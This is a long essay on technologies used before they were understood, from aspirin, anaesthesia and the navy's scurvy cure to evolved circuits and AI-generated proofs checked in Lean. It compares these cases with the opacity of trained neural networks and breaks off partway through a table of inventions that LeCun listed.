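Willow bark is an old remedy for fever. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* follows the chemistry from salicylic acid, which Johann Andreas Buchner isolated in 1827, to the stable compound that Bayer's chemists made in 1897, which the company named aspirin. Doctors knew the drug's formula, a suitable dose and its effects on fever, pain and swelling, but not what it acted on. Drug companies still developed rivals by looking for other chemicals with similar effects. *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* lists phenylbutazone in the 1940s, the fenamates in the 1950s and indomethacin in the 1960s.

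The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who coined the term "intellectual debt" for what accumulates when people use answers they cannot explain, dates the explanation of aspirin to 1995. Other writers date it to 1971. Both dates are defensible because they mark different steps in explaining how the drug works.

In *Inhibition of prostaglandin synthesis as a mechanism of action for aspirin-like drugs*, Vane (1971) showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that help to produce fever, pain and swelling. This explained how one pill could relieve all three. Vane shared a Nobel Prize in 1982 for his work on prostaglandins.

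In the mid-1970s Philip Majerus and his collaborators worked out what aspirin does to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* describes how they made part of the aspirin molecule, its acetyl group, radioactive so that they could follow it. The acetyl group breaks off and sticks to the enzyme.

Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995), in *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure*, found out why aspirin stops the enzyme from working. They grew crystals of the enzyme with a bromine-containing relative of aspirin attached and used X-rays to locate the atoms. The raw material for prostaglandins has to travel down a tunnel into the enzyme, and the fragment that aspirin attaches there blocks the tunnel. The researchers had spent six years developing a way to grow the crystals (UChicago Medicine, *How aspirin works*,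 1995).

The University of Chicago Chronicle overstated the result. Its 1995 article *How aspirin works* said the drug's workings had "remained a mystery until now", although Vane had won his Nobel Prize 13 years earlier. The later date may come from this article.

Each step let people predict something new. Platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, cannot make fresh enzyme. Because part of the aspirin molecule stays attached to the enzyme, a small daily dose disables platelets for the rest of their lives, about ten days. A drug that detached from the enzyme after a few hours would not have this effect. The review *Aspirin* reports that antiplatelet drugs, a group that includes low-dose aspirin, cut non-fatal heart attacks and strokes by 25% to 30% in patients who already have cardiovascular disease.

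Around 1991 several groups discovered that the enzyme has two forms. One works in nearly all cells and helps protect the stomach, while the other appears mainly during inflammation. UChicago Medicine notes that none of the 16 aspirin-like drugs then in use distinguished between them, which is why patients who took large doses for arthritis often got ulcers. The discovery gave chemists a reason to look for a drug that blocked only the inflammatory form. Two such drugs, celecoxib and rofecoxib, reached American patients in 1999. Most of the credit for these drugs belongs to the discovery of the two forms, since companies were already developing them by 1995.

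Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck's chemists had known exactly which enzyme they wanted to block, but that was not enough to predict all the effects of blocking it in patients.

### Modafinil and the meaning of "unknown"

Modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake, came out of a search for painkillers. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* recounts that in 1974 chemists at the French company Lafon found a compound that made mice more active, and modafinil is one of the substances the body makes from it.

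A 2023 label for modafinil, filed with the US regulator (FDA), lists the mechanism by which the drug promotes wakefulness as "unknown", but then gives a good deal of evidence about it. Modafinil binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells. The drug does not keep mice awake if they lack this protein. However, haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, did not stop modafinil from keeping rats awake, although it did stop amphetamine from doing so.

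Reviews interpret the evidence differently. *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems* concludes that modafinil works by blocking the dopamine transporter. It cites an experiment in which blocking two kinds of dopamine receptor at once prevented the drug's effect. Haloperidol acts mainly on one of these, which may explain the puzzling result in rats. *Modafinil for Promoting Wakefulness in Critically Ill Patients* still calls the mechanism unclear and suggests that noradrenaline, another signalling chemical, is also involved.

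Modafinil arguably already has most of the kind of explanation that aspirin had by 1971, but it is still some way from the kind aspirin had by 1995.

Regulators do not always require a known mechanism before they approve a treatment. In *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 27 treatments made from living human cells that the FDA had approved by February 2024. For at least four of them, including treatments for prostate cancer and damaged knee cartilage, the official documents state that nobody has established the mechanism.

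### General anaesthesia

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon operated on the man's neck. Others had used ether or nitrous oxide before him, but his demonstration made the practice famous. A year later James Young Simpson introduced chloroform in Edinburgh.

Doctors quickly learned how to use ether and chloroform, though nobody knew what either drug did to the brain. The London physician John Snow measured how much ether vapour air holds at different temperatures, designed inhalers that controlled the dose, and described the signs that show how deeply a patient is anaesthetised. Patients still died, including 15-year-old Hannah Greener, who was under chloroform for an operation on her toenail in January 1848.

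Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the more readily a substance dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose needed to anaesthetise an animal. Typical modern values for three gases show how well the rule works. The dose is the pressure of the gas, in atmospheres, at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin.

| Gas | Dose | Solubility in oil | Dose × solubility |
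|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | 1.04 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Isoflurane | 0.0115 | 91 | 1.0 |
| Halothane | 0.0075 | 224 | 1.7 |

The doses differ by a factor of nearly 140, but the products by a factor of less than two. A chemist can therefore estimate the strength of a new gas by measuring how well it dissolves in oil.

The rule led many researchers to think that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. However, some anaesthetic molecules come in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in fat but differ in strength. Alcohols dissolve better in fat as their carbon chains get longer, yet beyond about 12 carbon atoms they stop working as anaesthetics. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics block a firefly protein with no fat present, at roughly the doses that anaesthetise animals. Proteins can have greasy pockets, so the olive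 oil rule fits just as well if anaesthetics act directly on proteins.

The best evidence that an anaesthetic acts through a particular protein concerns two injected drugs, propofol and etomidate. Both strengthen the effect of the GABA-A receptor, which quietens nerve cells. In 2003 researchers bred mice with a single amino acid changed in one version of this receptor. Propofol and etomidate no longer stopped these mice from pulling a paw away from a painful pinch, although anaesthetic gases still largely did. By showing what happens when the receptor is altered, the experiment gives a good explanation of this effect, but only for these two drugs.

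No single target seems to explain all anaesthetics. Ketamine, xenon and nitrous oxide act mainly on other receptors. Researchers are also reconsidering the role of membranes, since a 2020 study proposed that some anaesthetics disturb clusters of fat molecules in the membrane, which opens a channel that quietens the cell.

Researchers disagree even more about how changes in receptors make a person unconscious. Some emphasise the brain circuits that control sleep, and others emphasise a breakdown of communication between regions of the cortex. They have no agreed theory of consciousness to help them decide.

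This affects patients, because anaesthetists cannot measure consciousness directly. In a 2017 study of 260 patients, researchers used a cuff to keep muscle relaxant out of one forearm, so that the hand could still move. Shortly after doctors inserted a breathing tube, about 5% of the patients squeezed the researcher's hand on command.

Knowing how the drugs work has so far contributed less to anaesthesia than to painkillers. Chemists found the anaesthetic propofol in the 1970s by screening compounds on animals. Anaesthesia nevertheless became far safer. A large American study in 1954 found that it contributed to the deaths of about one patient in 1,560, while estimates from the early 2000s are closer to one in 100,000. Most of the improvement came from better training, drugs and equipment, including monitors that warn of a lack of oxygen before it does harm.

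### How the navy lost its cure for scurvy

Scurvy makes the gums bleed and old wounds reopen, and it eventually kills. George Anson set out to sail around the world in 1740 with about 1,900 men. Well over half died, probably most of them from scurvy.

In 1747 James Lind, a naval surgeon, took 12 sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different remedy, such as cider, vinegar or seawater. One pair got two oranges and a lemon a day. When the fruit ran out after six days, one of them was fit for duty and the other was recovering faster than anyone else. But Lind wrongly thought that damp air caused scurvy by blocking perspiration, and he recommended preserving juice by heating it into a syrup, which destroys much of its vitamin C.

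The Admiralty began to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, after the physician Gilbert Blane argued for it. The usual ration was three-quarters of an ounce a day. Haslar, the naval hospital near Portsmouth, admitted more than a thousand patients with scurvy in 1780 and one or two in 1806.

The navy knew that lemons cured scurvy but not what in them did so. Many people assumed it was the acid, so limes, which are more acidic, looked like an excellent substitute. Limes also grew in Britain's West Indian colonies, whereas the lemons came from the Mediterranean. In the 1860s the navy switched to lime juice. Suppliers often let the juice stand exposed to air or ran it through copper pipes, and nobody had any reason to think this was harmful.

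For years nothing seemed to go wrong. Steamships had made voyages shorter, and scurvy takes time to develop. The active ingredient is vitamin C, and a simple model shows how the delay concealed the problem. A well-fed person has about 1,500 milligrams of it in the body and loses about 3% of the store each day. Scurvy appears when the store falls below about 300 milligrams. If S is the store and v the amount in the daily diet, then

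dS/dt = v − 0.03S

where t is the time in days. Three-quarters of an ounce of fresh lemon juice contains nearly 10 milligrams of vitamin C. Later tests found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective. For sailors who got no vitamin C from anything else, the model gives these results.

| Daily ration | Vitamin C per day | Store after six weeks | Scurvy begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh lemon juice | 9.6 mg | About 650 mg | Never (the store levels off at 320 mg) |
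| Fresh lime juice | 2.4 mg | About 480 mg | After about 62 days |
| No juice | 0 mg | About 430 mg | After about 54 days |

On a six-week voyage, crews given lemon juice, lime juice or no juice would all arrive healthy, and a captain could reasonably report that lime juice worked. On a three-month voyage, lime juice would hardly help. Even the lemon ration was barely sufficient, so losing a little vitamin C in storage could have made it inadequate for men who ate no other fresh food.

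The failure showed up on expeditions that spent months away from fresh food. George Nares took two ships to the Arctic in 1875 with plenty of lime juice, and about half of his roughly 120 men developed scurvy. An official inquiry blamed him for sending out sledging parties without juice. Other people concluded that citrus fruit had never been the cure. By 1900 many doctors believed that scurvy came from poisons in badly preserved meat. On Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, from 1901 to 1904, the doctor checked the tinned food for signs of decay, but men got scurvy anyway. They recovered on fresh seal meat, which contains some vitamin C, but people who blamed preserved meat saw the recovery as confirmation of their theory.

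In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, fed guinea pigs on grain to study a different disease, and the animals developed scurvy. The choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs, unlike rats and most other animals, cannot make their own vitamin C. Scientists could now test a food in weeks without sending anyone to sea. In 1918 Harriette Chick's group in London found that fresh lime juice was much weaker than lemon juice and that preserved lime juice was almost useless. Researchers identified the vitamin in 1932 and made it artificially the following year. Manufacturers could then measure how much a juice contained, find out how heat, air and copper destroyed it, and add it to foods that lacked it.

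The navy had excellent evidence for lemon juice, but it wrongly treated lime juice as the same remedy. Someone who does not know why a remedy works has to test it again after every change, even one that seems trivial. The navy could have caught its error without knowing about vitamins by repeating Lind's trial on a long voyage, this time comparing limes with lemons.

### Faster wheels without better theories

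People sometimes improve a technique without understanding it, by copying what worked and keeping changes that help. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment on this with 140 students in Lille, France.

The students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and on where its centre of mass was at the start. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Afterwards each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

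In the 14 chains that passed on only arrangements and speeds, the average speed of the students' final wheels rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. The average score on the test of understanding was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth, which is no real change.

Students in another 14 chains also passed on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. A student who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other worse. These students also tried fewer kinds of wheel, so they had less chance to notice what the theory left out.

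François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test of understanding was flawed. Osiurak explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* (Springer Nature Communities) that one of the three possible answers, that there was no difference between two wheels, was never right. Students who expected all three answers to be equally common might have chosen it a third of the time. The Lyon team built its own wheel, removed that option and wrote longer tests, and found that understanding rose along with wheel speed.

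*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, with 90 participants in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again. Scores on the test, which asked participants to compare pictures of wheels, rose only slightly and had no clear relation to wheel speed. But the participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was a poor measure because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing pictures of them.

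All three experiments found that wheels improve as people pass them on. The finding that understanding does not improve is much less secure, because it depends on how researchers measure understanding. The link between theories and speed in Gothenburg does not settle the matter either, because people who inherit faster wheels may find it easier to write a good theory about them. Defenders of the Lille experiment reply that the researchers never denied that reasoning helps and claimed only that improvement does not require it.

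That modest claim seems right, but the task also made copying easy, because the researchers had already decided what could vary and every arrangement was a small change from another. Moving weights along spokes is quite different from inventing the separate condenser, which Watt did by working out where steam engines were losing heat.

### Hidden facts and missing descriptions

Aspirin, modafinil and lemon juice were opaque only in the broad sense. To explain how they worked, researchers had to identify an enzyme, a transporter and a vitamin, respectively. This required new observations, including experiments with radioactive aspirin, altered mice and guinea pigs. The wheel in Lille is not opaque in either sense, because any physicist can explain it.

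Steam engines are a less clear case. Newcomen's and Watt's engines were opaque only in the broad sense, since nobody yet knew the laws of heat. But Carnot based his central argument on facts engineers already had and the common belief that perpetual motion is impossible, not on a new experiment. He described engines without mentioning pistons, valves or even steam. Explaining something that is opaque in the strict sense requires this kind of useful description of known facts. Clausius and Thomson did need new facts to complete the theory, above all Joule's measurements of heat and work.

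Anaesthesia is opaque in the broad sense today because nobody can record what every cell in a human brain is doing. Better instruments might make that possible without providing an explanation. Anaesthesia would be opaque in the strict sense if researchers had a complete record of the brain's cells and the rules they follow, but still could not say why one pattern of activity leaves a person unconscious and another does not.

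## Artefacts made by selection or search

James Watt decided what each part of his steam engine should do, even though he did not know the laws of heat. Maize farmers instead sowed seed from the plants they liked best, which changed the plant's insides without anyone choosing how. Engineers have since made circuits and antennas in a similar way, by keeping the designs that worked. Trained networks resemble the maize, circuits and antennas more closely than they resemble engines or pills, because training also keeps whatever works. If those artefacts are opaque too, a network's opacity may come from this kind of procedure rather than from machine learning in particular.

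### What breeders could explain

About 9,000 years ago, farmers in southern Mexico began to turn a wild grass called teosinte into maize. An ear of teosinte has roughly ten kernels, each in a stony case. The farmers' descendants grew cobs with hundreds of bare kernels thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

Farmers could explain that their maize was easy to eat because people had kept sowing seed from plants with that trait, but they could not say what in a seed made the new plant resemble its parent. Robert Bakewell, an eighteenth-century English sheep breeder, hired out his rams and compared their lambs on different farms, because a ram's looks don't reliably predict what its offspring will be like. His method was excellent, but he had no correct theory of heredity. Charles Darwin studied breeders' results for decades and still wrongly proposed that every part of the body sheds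 particles that collect in the reproductive organs.

In the twentieth century, geneticists gave breeders a formula for predicting progress:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on. If the parents weigh 10 kilograms more than average and h² is 0.3, their lambs should grow to about 3 kilograms more than average. Breeders can estimate h² by comparing relatives, without identifying any genes. Like a neural scaling law, the equation predicts the result of a procedure without describing the mechanism.

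The mechanism can be spread across many parts. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for high oil content, starting with 163 ears that averaged just under 5%. After 100 generations, the kernels contained about 20% oil. When geneticists later searched the plants' DNA for the cause, they found about 50 regions with mostly small effects, which together accounted for only about half of the inherited variation.

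Selection can also change things that nobody measured. Almost all Dalmatians have a faulty gene that raises their uric acid and can give them bladder stones, and breeders seem to have spread it by accident when they selected for crisp spots. Similarly, the classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow could score well whether it recognised the wolves or the snow that happened to appear with them.

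Bakewell's sheep already had working hearts and lungs when he began breeding them, whereas a network usually has random weights when training begins. Gradient descent also calculates a separate adjustment for every weight, while a breeder sees only how the whole animal turned out.

Before genetics, crops and livestock were opaque only in the broad sense, because the relevant parts were hidden. Scientists have since read the maize genome, which has more than two billion letters, but they do not know all the rules by which cells turn it into a plant. Dairy breeders can still predict a young bull's value from tens of thousands of places in its DNA, by adding up weights that a computer has fitted to data from earlier cattle. The predictions work well, although nobody knows what most of those places do.

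### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, applied the breeder's method to electronics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that he evolved on a real chip rather than in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which a computer can rewire by changing the contents of the chip's memory. It had 64 rows of 64 cells, and each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and combine them by a simple logical rule. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the array, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what those cells did and how they were connected.

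The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves take 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds to repeat.

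Thompson started with 50 random bit strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were bred from parents picked at random, with higher scorers more likely to be picked. To make each one, the computer usually spliced two parents together, then flipped an average of 2.7 bits. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

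| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly steady for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
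| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes |

The scoring rule had to reward very small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which counted only whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for a 1, failed. Gradient descent similarly needs a loss that changes gradually as the weights change.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at 0 or 1 and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed them. One such cell sent its own result nowhere, but fixing it severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

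The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the roughly 10 °C range the chip had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though a different member of the final population did almost perfectly there. After 100 more generations in the new region, the population again included a perfect circuit. Performance also fell on a second chip of the same model.

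By 1999 Thompson and a colleague had worked out much of the mechanism. The circuit measures how long the input stays high, which is 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher. While the input is high, the circuit's feedback loops settle. When the input drops, one part of the circuit begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted, and other parts turn that oscillation into a steady output within 200 nanoseconds. The unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths between these parts, where they slightly alter the timing of the signals.

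They could not explain how the circuit retained any information about the pulse's length. Every measurement indicated that the circuit was inactive during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere in the chip.

Our failure to explain Thompson's circuit is ordinary ignorance, since a sufficiently delicate measurement might settle how it works. Anyone can read the 1,800 bits that configure the circuit, just as anyone can read a network's weights, but the bits do not fully determine what the circuit does, because the result also depends on the silicon. A network's weights give the same outputs on any computer, apart from small rounding differences. Thompson's circuit is therefore opaque only in the broad sense.

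Thompson's evolved circuit still resembles trained networks in several ways. It isn't neatly divided into parts with separate jobs, and it became unreliable outside the conditions in which it evolved. Thompson studied it by switching parts off, and researchers study networks in much the same way. To make such circuits more dependable, he suggested evolving them on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, much as engineers train networks on varied data.

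A search confined to software, such as the one that produced Wolfram's grids of black and white cells, would remove the dependence on silicon. If nobody can find a mechanism in the complicated grids, they are opaque in the strict sense, even though they are not neural networks.

### An antenna that engineers could calculate

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas that looked like bent paper clips. Software had produced the shape by varying the bends in a wire, simulating how well each version sent and received signals, and keeping the better ones. When a change of orbit altered the requirements during development, the engineers ran the search again and had a new design in about a month.

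A person would be unlikely to draw this antenna, but it is much easier to explain than Thompson's circuit. Maxwell's equations relate the currents in a wire to the radio waves it gives off. An engineer can use them to calculate, from the positions of a few bends, how strongly the antenna transmits in each direction and how that would change if one bend moved. A copy with the same dimensions should work equally well.

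The engineers may still have no simple reason why this shape is better than thousands of others, but they have a derivation from general laws that also applies to antennas nobody has built. That is most of what a principled explanation requires. So trial and selection do not always produce something opaque. Here the search varied only a few parts, and an established theory covered everything it could produce.

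### Climate models and parts with names

Opacity can also arise without a search. Humphreys developed his definition for computer simulations, which people write. A large climate model contains equations for the movement of air and water that physicists understood long before computers existed, but it can still be hard to say which part of the model caused a particular result.

A climate model might divide the atmosphere into boxes 100 kilometres wide, which is far too coarse to show individual clouds. Modellers therefore write approximate rules for how clouds behave in a box, with adjustable numbers such as how quickly droplets turn into rain. They tune some of these numbers until the whole model matches observations, such as the amount of heat the Earth gives off to space. This tuning is a small search, and it may give a number in one part of the model a value that compensates for an error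 in another part.

Climate modellers tune the parts of a model to work together. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that this makes it very difficult to attribute the model's successes or failures to individual parts. If modellers replace the rules for clouds with better ones, the model may do worse, because they had tuned the other parts to the old rules.

But modellers can sometimes trace a result. In a simple account of global warming, the eventual rise in temperature is

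ΔT = F/λ

where F is the extra heat that the planet retains at first, in watts per square metre, and λ is how much more heat it sheds for each degree of warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air makes F about 3.7. If λ is 1.3, the planet warms by about 2.8 °C. If clouds also reflect less sunlight as the planet warms, and this lowers λ to 0.8, it warms by about 4.6 °C. Mark Zelinka and colleagues used this kind of analysis in 2020 to ask why many new climate models predicted more warming than their predecessors. They traced most of the increase to low clouds outside the tropics.

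Researchers could do this because the climate models contained code written to represent clouds, so they knew where to look and what the numbers meant. Tuning can blur the meaning of a part in a climate model, but researchers can still check the part's description against the physics. A hidden unit in a neural network starts with no assigned meaning, so researchers have to discover what function, if any, it acquired in training.

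### Proofs that nobody has read

A mathematical proof is an unusual artefact because someone can confirm that it is correct without knowing how anyone thought of it. Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem raised this issue in the 1970s.

Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by assuming that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest one. They showed that it must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that any five-colour map containing one of these arrangements could be replaced by a smaller map that also needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, put the number of cases at 1,834 and the computing time at over a month.

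The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the theorem therefore rested on an experiment. He reasoned that mathematicians accepted it partly because they trusted carefully written programs to be reliable, which they could know only from experience. Tyler Burge disagreed. Mathematicians rely on memory to work through a long proof, but they do not cite its reliability as a premise. Burge thought a computer could play a similar role if it carried out reasoning that people understood.

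Duede and Davey side with Burge, because Appel and Haken could say at any moment which case the program was checking and how. But if a neural network that had never misjudged a map reported that all 1,834 cases were fine, mathematicians would have strong evidence for the theorem but no proof, since they would not know what reasoning, if any, the network had carried out.

They also describe a way round the problem. An opaque system could write out a full proof, and a simple program that people understand could check that every line follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians would then know that the theorem was true, even if the proof was too long to read and nobody knew how the system had found it.

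By November 2026, AI companies were presenting major results this way. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The conjecture is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication.

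Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, gives the minimum number of steps in Anthropic's proof as

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

for an n-by-n table, where c is a positive constant. With logarithms to base 2, this equals n raised to the power c·(log n)^(1/3). If c were 1, the power would be 2 for a table with 256 rows and 3 for one with about 134 million. It grows very slowly but never stops, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

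An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no mathematician had read the whole proof when Anthropic posted it. But the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson points out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that such a check gives assurance well beyond what journals normally demand.

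People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the theorem they had in mind, a concern Gasarch raises in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). This is much less work than reading the proof, because a mistake in the definitions could matter, but a computer has already checked the steps that follow from them.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

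A checked proof can leave mathematicians without an explanation of why the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives an example from his first term as a graduate student in 1985. His adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a manuscript by Johan Håstad, and he spent many hours confirming every step. When Sipser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had none. He understood the result properly only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

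The problem is greater when the proof is very long. Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

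A proof of that length resembles a printout of a network's weights, in that a reader can see every line but cannot tell which lines matter. However, a proof with true premises and valid steps must have a true conclusion, whereas a network can carry out every multiplication correctly and still misclassify a dog as a wolf.

Many proofs are also easier for mathematicians to understand because they already know the concepts involved. Fortnow could outline the Anthropic proof the day after its release. It divides the problem into two cases. It settles one with rank, a standard measure from algebra, and the other with diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Other proofs look less familiar. A large batch of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions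 to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, described the proof's central construction as "alien craziness" (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

None of these proofs explains the network that found it. A mathematician might understand every idea in the proof that VP ≠ VNP without learning why Claude tried those ideas or whether it would succeed on the next problem.

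### Discovery with an opaque guide

Duede argues that scientists can often accept a network's opacity, because they need reasons to believe a finding but do not need to justify how they came to think of it. They can therefore use a network to help decide where to look, and support what they find by other means.

One of Duede's examples concerns knots. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a whole number that they calculate by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, when guessing would have given about 25%, so there was probably a connection. They then measured how sensitive the network's errors were to each input and found that three quantities mattered most. From these they defined a new one, the slope, and guessed a formula. They found counterexamples to their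 first guess, revised it, and proved that

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj^(−3)

where σ is the signature, c is a constant, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. The proof does not mention the network and would be just as good if the idea had come from a dream.

Duede argues that the network's opacity did not matter, because the mathematicians did not have to look inside it to find the three quantities. In Duede's view, looking inside showed them only which inputs were useful, and they could have found this out more slowly by training networks on different combinations of inputs.

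The other example is a deep network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Geophysicists found that three known measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a model that had only two adjustable numbers. Their result makes the deep network look less impressive, but it supports Duede's point that scientists can judge an idea separately from the system that suggested it.

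As Duede accepts, the argument does not cover cases where the network's output is itself the finding, such as when a network predicts the shape of a protein or a doctor uses one to make a diagnosis. Most uses of learned systems do not produce something that can be checked the way a Lean proof can. Researchers can test a predicted shape in the laboratory, but a patient may need treatment before anyone can check the diagnosis.

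### What these artefacts share with trained networks

| Artefact | Did people keep what worked? | Are its parts and rules open to inspection? | Did its parts have assigned meanings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Yes | Yes | Only the inputs and outputs |
| Maize | Yes | Only partly | No |
| Thompson's circuit | Yes | The settings are, but not all of the physics | The cells were meant for logic, but the circuit used them in other ways |
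| NASA's antenna | Yes | Yes | No |
| Climate model | Only in tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Lean-checked AI proof | The AI system came from training | Yes | Yes, the definitions state them |

The antenna matches a trained network in most of these respects, but engineers can explain it because it has few parts and Maxwell's equations cover them all. Selection seems to lead to lasting opacity when it acts on many interacting parts and nobody has a theory of what they do together. Neural networks and Wolfram's larger grids both meet these conditions, which suggests that the opacity does not depend on gradient descent or anything else specific to machine learning.

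## Arguments over whether learned systems are a new case

People used steam engines, willow bark and selectively bred maize long before anyone could explain them, so a trained network may seem like one more example of an old pattern. Writers who disagree usually make one of two claims. The first is that networks lack an explanation for a reason that did not apply to earlier artefacts, which would make their opacity a new kind. The second is that the kind is familiar, but there is now far more of it or it is harder to remove. An argument may also hold for the broad sense of explanatory opacity but not the strict sense, which covers only artefacts whose parts and rules are open to inspection.

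### Alchemy and James Watt

In December 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and told the audience that their field had come to resemble alchemy. Researchers relied on many methods that nobody understood. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. The historical argument that LeCun gave in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* is roughly this:

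1. Inventors have almost always built working devices before anyone had a theory to explain them.
2. Deep learning works, and theory has not caught up with it yet.
3. Therefore, its lack of theory is normal and does not make it alchemy.

LeCun also suggested that this happens because theorists prefer to study simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only when they become practically important. He compared blaming deep learning for its missing theory to blaming Watt for not being Carnot.

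LeCun listed five inventions. The first two columns of this table are his.

| Invention | Theory that came later | What the makers could already use | What the theory explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope (1608) | Optics | Three centuries of experience with spectacle lenses | How two lenses magnify, and which pair gives a wider view |
| Steam engine (1712) | Thermodynamics | Measurements of air pressure | The limit on the work an engine can get from heat |
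| Aeroplane (1903) | Aerodynamics | Newton's mechanics and the Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tests | How wings produce lift, and why long, narrow ones waste less energy |
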